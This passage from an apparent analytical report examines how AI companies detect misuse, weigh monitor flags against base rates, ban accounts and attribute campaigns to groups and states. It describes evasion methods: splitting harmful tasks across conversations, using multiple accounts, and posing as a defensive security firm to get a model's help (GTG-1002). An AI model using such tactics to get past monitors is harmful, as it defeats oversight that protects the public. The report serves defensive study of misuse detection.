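| Flagged by the monitor | 931 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Flagged, with a second signal | 466 | 250 | 65% |

A flag has a substantial likelihood ratio of about 19 (93.1/5), but it is right only 1.8% of the time because harmless users far outnumber malicious ones. It would be right about 16% of the time if one user in 100 were malicious, and about 0.2% of the time if one in 10,000 were.

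The second signal in the table appears for 50% of malicious users and 0.5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. It might be a victim's credible report connecting the account to an attack. About a third of the people with both signals are still harmless, and requiring both misses more than half of the malicious users.

The 65% figure also assumes that the two signals are independent. A second AI model reading the same conversation probably wouldn't be independent of the monitor, because whatever misled the monitor could mislead it too. If the second model also flagged 50% of the malicious users the monitor had flagged and 10% of the harmless ones, 8.5% of the users flagged by both would be malicious, instead of 65%.

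The real error rates could be higher or lower than the assumed ones. Alfano and colleagues deliberately used challenging harmless transcripts, so a monitor might flag ordinary conversations less often. But they excluded chunks from scoring when the labelling model could not classify them as harmful or harmless, so the test omits many of the ambiguous requests that investigators find hardest. An AI system also played the attacker in many of the transcripts, and real attackers may behave differently.

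False flags also accumulate when a monitor checks many conversations by the same person. If each harmless conversation had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a user with 20 harmless conversations would have a 64% chance of at least one flag. Even at 0.1% per conversation, a user with 500 would have a 39% chance. In practice, some users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. Someone who analyses malware for a living could be flagged every day, so a long list of flags may only reflect the user's job.

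A platform may still have good reason to refuse a request from someone who is probably harmless. Let p be the probability that the user would cause harm with the answer, H the harm that refusing would prevent, and C the cost of refusing a harmless user. Refusing is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the threshold for refusing is about 0.1%. If closing an account prevents the same harm but is 100 times as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the threshold for closing it is about 9%. Suppose for simplicity that every malicious user would act. A single flag, at 1.8%, would then justify refusing the request but not closing the account, while both signals together would justify closing it. Accusing someone of a crime requires much stronger evidence than either decision.

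### Judging patterns over time

Single conversations often contain too little evidence to separate attackers from other users. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of an attack. The company says it therefore focuses on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions.

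A pattern of behavior can add evidence about intent. The Russian-speaking developer used several accounts and returned to the same code in different conversations, which OpenAI considered more consistent with continuing development than with occasional testing. This pattern helps rule out someone playing a game, because most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. It is less useful for ruling out a security professional, who may also work on the same code for weeks.

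Evidence from outside the chats was more conclusive. OpenAI had seen the operators post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups, but it could not independently verify what they did outside its platform. A chat history can therefore support a judgement that someone meant harm without showing whether they acted.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a way to judge many conversations together. They first found that AI agents were more likely to complete a harmful task when it was split across separate conversations. The average success rate across nine models was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message and 37.4% when it was split.

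The Magnet detector ignores users' stated reasons because users can easily lie. Experts list in advance the components each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads only the chatbot's answers and records which components each conversation supplied. Magnet combines the records for each user ID and flags the user once they have obtained a large enough share of the components for any one kind of attack. Requesting the same component again does not increase this share.

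The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each conversation separately. The other picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history and judged those together. The published percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
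| Each conversation separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Looking across conversations clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message method, a difference that could be chance. Magnet's advantage was clearer when Isak and Dressman flooded a history with 25 copies of the messages from one conversation. The share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% with the 20-message method and from 73% to 66% with Magnet.

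About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct in this test, but only because half of the scenarios were attacks. Magnet flagged 75% of the attacks and 3.6% of the other scenarios, a likelihood ratio of about 21, which is close to that of the Reflection AI monitor. If one user in 1,000 were malicious, about 2% of Magnet's flags would be correct. Judging each conversation separately gives a ratio of about 25, although three false flags are too few for a reliable comparison. In this test, longer histories helped find more attackers but did not make a flag more trustworthy.

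Magnet also tracks what a user has obtained, not what they meant to do. Some of its harmless scenarios came from simulated attacks that had failed. Magnet could therefore classify an incompetent criminal as harmless and a web developer who happened to collect the right components as an attacker. The test covered only two kinds of attack, and Magnet can't detect an attack that no expert has described.

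Magnet never removes a component from a user's record, so innocent users can accumulate more of them over time. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five components, Magnet flags anyone who has four, and an ordinary user has an independent 5% chance each month of innocently obtaining each one. The chance of a false flag would be about 3 in 100,000 after one month and 14% after a year. Deleting old entries would reduce these errors, but patient attackers could then wait for their records to expire.

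Pooling can also combine the behaviour of different people. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. One account may serve thousands of people. If a threshold depends on the number of violations rather than their share of all requests, a large customer will reach it sooner than a small one with equally well-behaved users.

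Judging patterns is also more intrusive than checking one message. A system like Magnet has to examine the answers in everyone's conversations, even if they never do anything suspicious, and keep a lasting record of what each person obtained. Attackers could evade it by using several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest investigating whether payment methods, devices or network addresses could link such accounts, but linking them this way would sometimes combine the records of relatives who share a card or a computer.

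They also suggest adapting the method to detect users whose delusions or suicidal thoughts are getting worse. This might help some of them get support earlier. But a platform would have to infer people's mental health from months of private conversations, using a method designed to find attackers.

### Security researchers banned by mistake

In October 2026 a well-known security researcher who goes by log4j published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. They had used OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer it, that is, to work out how it functions without its original code. Two days later, on October 23, OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse". According to 凤凰网, log4j lost access to a balance of about $500. The researcher said they had never used OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities or write attack code.

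OpenAI restored the account on November 3 and sent an email apologising for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, without explaining what had gone wrong. The story relies on log4j's posts and screenshots, but the apology is strong evidence that the company considered the ban a mistake.

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that users of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had also run into safety checks, warnings or account restrictions. Some were trying to repair devices that manufacturers had abandoned, or to remove surveillance advertising from their televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries".

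Koebler suspects another motive and argues that AI companies are protecting hardware manufacturers from their own customers. Gogineni's statement and the later apology suggest instead that OpenAI's blocks were mistakes, but they don't explain the refusals by Anthropic's Claude.

The Log4j case did not involve a jailbreak attempt, so it shows that a platform can mistake ordinary security research for an attack. A red teamer who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards would probably find it harder to prove that a ban was wrong, because their conversations would contain real violations.

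Public attention may affect who gets an account back. Speak reported in *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the developer of the AI agent software OpenClaw, for "suspicious activity" in April 2026. Steinberger posted the notice on X, and Anthropic restored his account within hours, after the post had spread. The timing doesn't prove that the post caused the decision. The cases journalists hear about involve well-known people, so they can't show how often platforms ban unknown researchers by mistake or how many of those researchers get their accounts back.

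According to Koebler, some users have responded by moving to models they can run on their own computers, where the original platform cannot see what they do. If hobbyists and researchers with harmless purposes are the most likely to leave, the share of malicious users among those who stay will rise.

### Asking users to prove their purpose

Verified-access programmes reduce the need to guess. A user tells the company who they are and what work they do, and the company relaxes some of its safeguards if it accepts the explanation. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and getting approval that afternoon, once the company knew more about them.

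Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of access under the company's Cyber Verification Program. Organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any level, but customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply only for Defense Access. Another version of that help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, explains that users don't need approval to review code, fix known problems or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Safeguards may interrupt them if they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

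Approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic (2026) told one applicant by email that ransomware development remains forbidden for everyone, and that approved users may still have permitted work blocked by mistake.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must now show government ID and log in with a physical security key. Those who don't meet the login requirement return to the standard level of access. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to comply, and organisations go through a separate process, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

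These checks establish identity much better than purpose. A verified employee of a security company can still misuse a model, and a criminal might steal a verified account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires the security key. In the Japanese version of the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. The checks may still deter some people, because anyone who misuses their own verified account has already told OpenAI who they are.

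The requirements exclude many people with legitimate purposes. Researchers who work under a pseudonym have to reveal their real names, at least to the company. Hobbyists may have no employer or client to name. Inie and colleagues interviewed a penetration tester, who could easily have described a professional need, and a cannabis farm worker, who might have struggled to.

Privacy can also be an obstacle. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* required members to let the company retain their data. API customers whose contracts prevented this could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. A security firm that had promised its clients not to let anyone else store their data would have had to break that promise or go without access.

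Restrictions based on location and nationality can exclude people whatever their purpose. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon disabled access to it after a US order restricted the model for foreign nationals, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Such rules treat a person's origin as a sign of danger, although most foreign security researchers are defenders too.

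A platform should not treat the lack of verification as a sign of bad intent. If 2% of harmless users and no malicious ones had verified accounts, malicious users would be only 1.02 times as likely as harmless ones to be unverified (a likelihood ratio of 100/98). The ratio would be higher among people who do advanced security work and know about the programme, but some of them would be unverified because the company had turned them down or they could not meet its conditions.

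## Attributing accounts to groups, companies and states

Some people who try to get around a model's rules do it as part of a job. They may work for a criminal group, an advertising agency or a police department. AI companies now regularly publish their conclusions about who these people work for. Those conclusions reach newspapers and governments, so a wrong attribution can do more damage than wrongly closing an account.

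In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They separate three questions: how an attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who was responsible and why. Technical evidence can largely answer the first, but the last also requires political judgement. An AI platform similarly starts with accounts, works out who operates them, then tries to identify the operators' organisation and its sponsor.

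### From an account to a sponsor

An investigator first has to show that the same people control a set of accounts. A payment card or private document that appears in several accounts is good evidence. A shared network address is much weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic treats three Chinese surveillance cases as one operation, and it saw the same commercial VPN exit point in two of them.

Stolen access can lead investigators to the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use Claude. The hacktivist's software rotated the keys so that the attacks blended into the key owners' normal traffic. An investigator who trusted the account names would have blamed the victims of the theft. Resold access causes a similar problem. One account that Anthropic investigated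 was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Linking an account's operators to an organisation requires evidence that they work for it, such as internal documents, instructions from a manager or a public record of somebody's job. Linking the organisation to a sponsor requires evidence that someone outside it ordered or paid for the work, not just that the two share opinions.

Anthropic did not name a sponsor in two of its cases. The company traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, partly because the sites ran on the same hosting setup. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically supporting its government. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them and found no evidence that any government directed the work. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to invent news that favoured the Awami League,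 a party out of power, but Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

Uncertainty grows with each of the three steps, as it does in judgements of danger. An analyst who is 70% sure of each step, given the ones before it, could call every step "likely" on the US intelligence scale. But the probability that all three are true is only 34%, which is "unlikely" on the same scale.

A confirmed link to a state doesn't establish wrongdoing. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science.

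### False clues

In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Different analysts found similarities to earlier attacks from North Korea, China and Russia. The most striking clue was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program, recording which tools built it. The header exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group.

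The security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a software component that did not yet exist when those tools came out. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from the North Korean malware to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and the British government said the attackers had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

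The exact match was strong evidence against coincidence, but it was almost no evidence against forgery by someone who had a copy of the North Korean malware. Kaspersky exposed the deception through a detail the forger had failed to change.

Many of the clues in a prompt are even easier to fake than a Rich header. Anyone can have a prompt translated, work at unusual hours or claim a false employer. Evidence that a user controls a particular mailbox, or generated a text before it appeared on a propaganda account, is harder to fake because both require real access.

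Operators already try to disguise their output. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian, but they gave those instructions in Russian. OpenAI therefore had a clue that readers of the posts lacked. An impostor who expected the platform to check the prompts could write those in a false language too, and if this worked, a threat report would attribute the case to the wrong country.

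Another clue was an article on the institute's website that called Germany's former governing alliance, known as the traffic-light coalition, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so the phrase probably came from a machine translation. It is good evidence of the original text's language, but it doesn't show who wrote the text or paid for it.

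Some clues fit each possible explanation equally well, so they don't help choose between them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts that drafted emails to US officials and policy analysts on behalf of a Hong Kong consulting firm. OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably in mainland China because they wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. That is reasonable evidence, although many people from the mainland live in Hong Kong. OpenAI also noted that the accounts were mostly active during mainland business hours, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone, so the hours don't help decide between the two locations.

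### OpenAI's June 2026 report

The two account clusters in OpenAI's June 2026 report show how much the strength of a clue depends on the claim it is used to support. OpenAI named them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". The first produced posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the second produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy.

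OpenAI published no likelihood ratios, so the ratings below are rough judgements. "Very weak" means a ratio close to 1, "weak" up to about 3, "moderate" about 3 to 10, "strong" about 10 to 100, and "very strong" above about 100. The first column compares people in mainland China with people elsewhere, the second compares covert campaigners with ordinary users in China, and the third compares a campaign for the state with a private one from the same country.

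| Evidence | In mainland China | Covert campaign | For the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clusters: prompts in Simplified Chinese | Strong | Very weak | Very weak |
| Both clusters: VPN use, once the language is known | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Both clusters: generated text and images on X accounts that looked fake | Very weak | Very strong | Very weak |
| Data centres: uploaded work report on fake personas and avoiding detection | Weak | Very strong | Depends on unpublished details |
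| Data centres: requests for insults against Chinese dissidents | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Tariffs: terminology of China's public security system | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Tariffs: a user calls their own accounts a "water army" | Moderate | Very strong | Very weak |
| Tariffs: cartoons must show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |

The evidence for covert campaigns is convincing. The uploaded report discussed building trustworthy "daily life" personas, keeping backup accounts and preventing Facebook from noticing coordination. The accounts' output then appeared on X under the names of apparently fake Americans, which wouldn't be explained by the report being a researcher's or novelist's work. One user also called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for groups of accounts that flood a discussion, and so came close to describing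 the operation outright.

There is less evidence about employers. OpenAI judges that the data-centre operators likely belonged to a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. It doesn't name the company or the clients, or say what evidence supports this judgment. The judgment may be well founded, but readers can't assess it.

For the tariff cluster, OpenAI relied heavily on vocabulary. Users asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioners, police incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai. Police officers would write that way, but so would people who sell services to them. Anthropic linked similar work on "stability maintenance", an official term for suppressing unrest, to a cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau. It attributed a separate system for monitoring public opinion to a contractor,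 with medium confidence. The vocabulary can therefore suggest a link to the security system, but it doesn't show whether the writer works in it, sells to it or studies it.

OpenAI did not name an institution and said only that the accounts likely supported activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The restraint is appropriate, but "aligned" is a very broad term that would also cover a patriotic volunteer's posts. The report's title calls both operations "PRC-linked", which could refer to the People's Republic of China as a place or as a government.

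OpenAI also wrote that the tariff cluster was connected to a network that had attacked OpenAI itself. From late 2025, apparently fake X accounts in this network claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on their behaviour to make the connection. They repeatedly reposted and interacted with accounts from the tariff campaign. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours, and every account that quoted it looked fake.

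This is good evidence of coordination, because genuine users would probably have quoted an ordinary post too. It is weaker evidence of a single client, because the accounts could have interacted in the same way if both campaigns had bought reposts from the same commercial supplier. Such suppliers exist. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a Facebook page called "Farmtown5" that a Russian operation had apparently acquired and renamed "Kenya Watchtower".

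OpenAI was more cautious about another overlap. An X account in the tariff campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI said the match was not enough to establish a connection, since anyone can copy an image. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) had described the ChatGPT accounts in that earlier case as only "potentially affiliated" with the operation. If each report treated the previous one's possible links as facts, a series of weak matches could look like one large, well-documented campaign.

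### An email address as a link

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) contains a much stronger link. The company had banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of a hacking group already known to two security firms, Proofpoint, which calls it UNK_DROPPITCH, and Volexity, which calls it UTA0388. In at least one case, the same email address was reportedly used to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware.

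An email address from a known phishing campaign is stronger evidence of who is behind an account than the use of Simplified Chinese, because hundreds of millions of people write in Simplified Chinese and very few control any one mailbox. An innocent user is very unlikely to register with such an address. The main alternatives are that the hackers forged the address, hijacked an innocent person's mailbox or bought it from someone who had also used it for ChatGPT. The account's users were writing phishing emails and code that resembled the group's known malware, which makes these alternatives less likely.

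The address only connects an account to a group of hackers. To connect the hackers to a government, OpenAI relied on their use of Chinese and on their targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, US think tanks and groups critical of the Communist Party. It wrote that the hackers showed "hallmarks consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence. Only the account or accounts registered with such an address are directly linked to the group. The link for the other accounts depends on OpenAI having clustered them correctly.

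### What operators disclosed and what analysts inferred

Operators tell chatbots about their work, which gives platforms evidence that victims of an attack rarely get. OpenAI's February 2026 report mentions scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

The same report contains a careful test of such a disclosure. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI associates with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the status report, the operation had launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

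OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were new, and their memes covered topics from the status report. Almost nobody had seen the posts, and no YouTube video in the campaign had more than four views. An outsider was unlikely to know about the hashtag, so the user probably had inside knowledge of the operation.

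A second match is less informative. The user called a website that published dissidents' personal details a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024, but anyone who had visited that site could have known them.

Neither match confirms the user's larger claims, such as that one province had 300 operators or that agents impersonated US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove everything the user described. People may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, so admissions of failure are easier to believe than boasts. For example, this user recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments.

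The table separates what operators claimed from what analysts concluded in several cases.

| Case | What the operators disclosed or claimed | What the company concluded, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian propaganda (Anthropic) | Their locations, institutions and jobs | Three named state institutions, from the disclosures, official document footers and public records |
| Dossiers on religious leaders (Anthropic) | One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state | An operation aligned with the Chinese government, largely from its choice of targets |
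| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (Anthropic) | A file of instructions named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as recipients | A link to officials of that government, with high confidence |
| Anti-torpedo system (Anthropic) | The user posed as a US defence manufacturer | A person associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, which Anthropic could not identify |
| Armed drone swarm (Anthropic) | The users said Russia's Defence Ministry and other state bodies had funded them | A freelance team with ties to a regional university; Anthropic could not verify the funding |
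| Burke Institute (OpenAI) | The website gave an address in Israel | Operators very likely in Russia, who wrote their prompts in Russian |

The Iranian case is the strongest of these because the evidence comes from several sources. The operators had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Public sources confirmed the roles of several individuals. In the anti-torpedo case, by contrast, Anthropic rejected the user's own description. An analyst who accepts disclosures that fit a theory and dismisses the rest as lies can end up just confirming what they already believed, so they have to judge disclosures against independent evidence.

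Operators can also be sincerely mistaken about whom they work for. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America called "Dark Clark". Russian operatives appeared to use a fabricated identity to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and recruited local people to do real research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI, the evidence suggests that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

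If one of those researchers had used ChatGPT, their prompts would have described a legitimate job at a research centre. An investigator could have taken the description for a cover story and the researcher for a Russian agent. The evidence about who controlled the centre had to come from the people running it. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to "unspecified higher ups", according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports are good evidence that the operation had a hierarchy, but they don't identify who was at the top.

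Some online traces suggest that a few real people in Israel represented the Burke Institute at conferences or submitted articles for it. OpenAI wrote that it could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the operators in Russia. They might have been partners, employees or dupes.

A campaign can also come from a country without its government's involvement. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI traced activity to Russia but thought it consistent with the work of a marketing company. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentina had arrested. Its operators worked from several countries, and one, in Pakistan, was for hire.

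### How Anthropic words its attributions

Anthropic's best-known attribution concerns GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for attackers it has seen misusing AI. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that this group had used Claude against about 30 targets, after telling the model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but published little of the evidence for that judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored" without explaining the change. It might have become less certain or just chosen its words less carefully.

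Anthropic describes GTG-20006 with different degrees of certainty within a single report. It calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also describes one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. Elsewhere in the report, it calls the group "a state espionage operator" without qualification.

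Saying that evidence is "consistent with" a claim gives only half of a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Speaking Russian is consistent with working for Russian intelligence, but also with being an ordinary Russian criminal. The group's targets are more useful for distinguishing between the two. The group spent days analysing a stolen vision system for military drones and targeted Ukrainian officials through hotel Wi-Fi. A criminal might sell such material, but a state at war with Ukraine has a much more obvious use for it.

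Anthropic's evidence on ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, is weaker. The company first describes several groups of hackers as "suspected to be affiliates" and later just calls them affiliates. It acknowledges that they seemed to use their own tools and ways of working, but says their approaches and objectives show that they are part of one operation. Many criminals steal passwords, copy customer data and demand money, so this similarity alone has a low likelihood ratio. Shared infrastructure, payments or messages between the hackers would be much better evidence.

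In one case the published facts fit several explanations. Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their software collected foreign military material and scanned foreign governments, which suggests a state customer. But the operators aimed their hands-on attacks only at victims inside China, which is odd for foreign espionage. They could have been contractors, ambitious students or both, and Anthropic does not name a sponsor.

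The company is most confident about distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. It attributes covert campaigns to specific Chinese AI developers "with high confidence". The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

These cases show that a group of accounts does not necessarily represent one organisation. The developers often reached Claude through proxy services, which create thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen cards and sell access to them. When Anthropic banned one set of accounts used by Alibaba, the company moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second set also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing the whole set to Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' activity.

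The writer of a prompt might not know that Claude received it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. The footage is evidence about the customer's work, but it isn't evidence that they chose an American model or evaded its restrictions. If a customer had tried to jailbreak Kimi, the attempt could have reached Anthropic from an account the customer had never heard of.

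Anthropic describes in detail what the distillation systems did, but says much less about how it identified the companies operating them. It does give a reason for MiniMax, which is that a proxy service run by a company with no obvious links to MiniMax offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. That supports the view that the service existed to collect American models' answers. It doesn't show that MiniMax owned the service, so readers have to take Anthropic's word for that.

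### Whether outsiders can check

Critics attacked the GTG-1002 report for this reason. The security blogger djnn complained that it contained none of the technical indicators, such as network addresses or malware fingerprints, that other defenders normally use to look for the same attacker. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that AI companies were using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

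The companies have clear interests in the claims they make. OpenAI needs data centres, and its June report exposes a foreign campaign against them. Anthropic accuses competitors of stealing from it. An account of a dangerous attack can also advertise how capable a model is. This is a reason to want evidence from someone with different interests, though it doesn't make any of the claims false.

The June report might also lead people who remember only the headlines to suspect genuine opponents of data centres of involvement in the campaign. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* stressed that the campaign had achieved "basically nothing". OpenAI also found little engagement and no sign of a shift in public opinion, and it called the debate over data centres legitimate. The operators had attached their comments to real news stories about electricity prices. Many Americans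 share their complaint, so a post that makes it is almost worthless as evidence of a Chinese connection.

The companies do publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic admits that Claude helped build surveillance tools and that one user overcame a refusal by asking again. OpenAI often writes that it could not confirm something. Such admissions are some evidence of good faith, though a company still chooses which cases to publish.

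Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes many of the indicators that critics had found missing a year earlier, such as domains, network addresses and social media accounts. Outsiders can use these to check part of the attribution. In the LKM case, they can look for the shared hosting identifier on the fake news sites, or compare the nearly identical articles that several of the sites published within three minutes on September 11, 2025. These checks can establish that the sites belong together, but not that Claude wrote the articles or that the account belonged to LKM, because only Anthropic has the prompts and account records.

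Publishing those records would expose the private conversations of people who might be innocent, and would teach attackers what to hide. Anthropic similarly withheld the names, institutions and countries in five cases of biological research, saying that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm and that identifying them could endanger them. As a result, nobody outside the company can test its suspicions about them.

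Private sharing partly fills the gap. Both companies pass indicators to other firms, and Anthropic also reports sharing intelligence with authorities. A social network can check whether the accounts behind a campaign use the same devices or phone numbers, which an AI company can't see. But the public rarely learns what the recipients found, so the fact that a company shared its evidence doesn't confirm its attribution.

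The best support for an attribution comes from people who reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. Proofpoint and Volexity had described the phishing group from its attacks, without needing data from ChatGPT accounts. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had documented the products of the surveillance company S2T in 2023, three years before Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a similar system. The research project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

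Agreement between two investigations is weaker evidence if one started from the other's conclusion. OpenAI told Anthropic about a Kenyan operation that had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found matching activity on Claude. The match is some evidence that the activity was real, but Anthropic already knew what to look for. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation. If the agencies relied on evidence from American AI companies, their accusation gives the claim official backing but adds little new information.

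Corroboration may also support only part of an attribution. X suspended the accounts that had complained about stolen ChatGPT data, and OpenAI says that X did so independently. This supports the judgement that the accounts were fake, but not that their operators were in China, let alone that they worked for its government.

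## How AI platforms record, review, act on and share what they infer

A threat report covers a few dozen cases at most. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so outsiders see the reasoning behind almost none of its decisions. A wrong inference in an unpublished case can still get someone banned, be shared with another company or lead to a police visit.

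### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company first detects and reviews possible violations. Automated systems scan what users write and do. These systems use classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then examine flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation.

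OpenAI's rules also prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, so a jailbreak attempt can break the rules even if the user wanted nothing harmful. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. To do that, it has to decide which accounts belong to the same person, and it can get this wrong.

Platforms can take some actions without a human decision. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Repeated misuse can lead to loss of access. Human reviewers may also be scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

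A summary can save reviewers from reading months of chats, but it can also introduce errors. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts relied on such summaries. If a summary calls a file "the user's malware" when the user found it on an infected computer, anyone who reads only the summary will mistake a victim for an attacker.

Microsoft and Google have described parts of a similar process. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service listed automated classification, a search for repeated abuse and review of flagged prompts. Approved business customers could opt out of human review. The same year, Google's threat researchers reported disabling the accounts of hacking groups that misused its Gemini models.

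The published descriptions leave gaps at every step:

| Step | What OpenAI and Anthropic describe | What those descriptions leave out |
|---|---|---|
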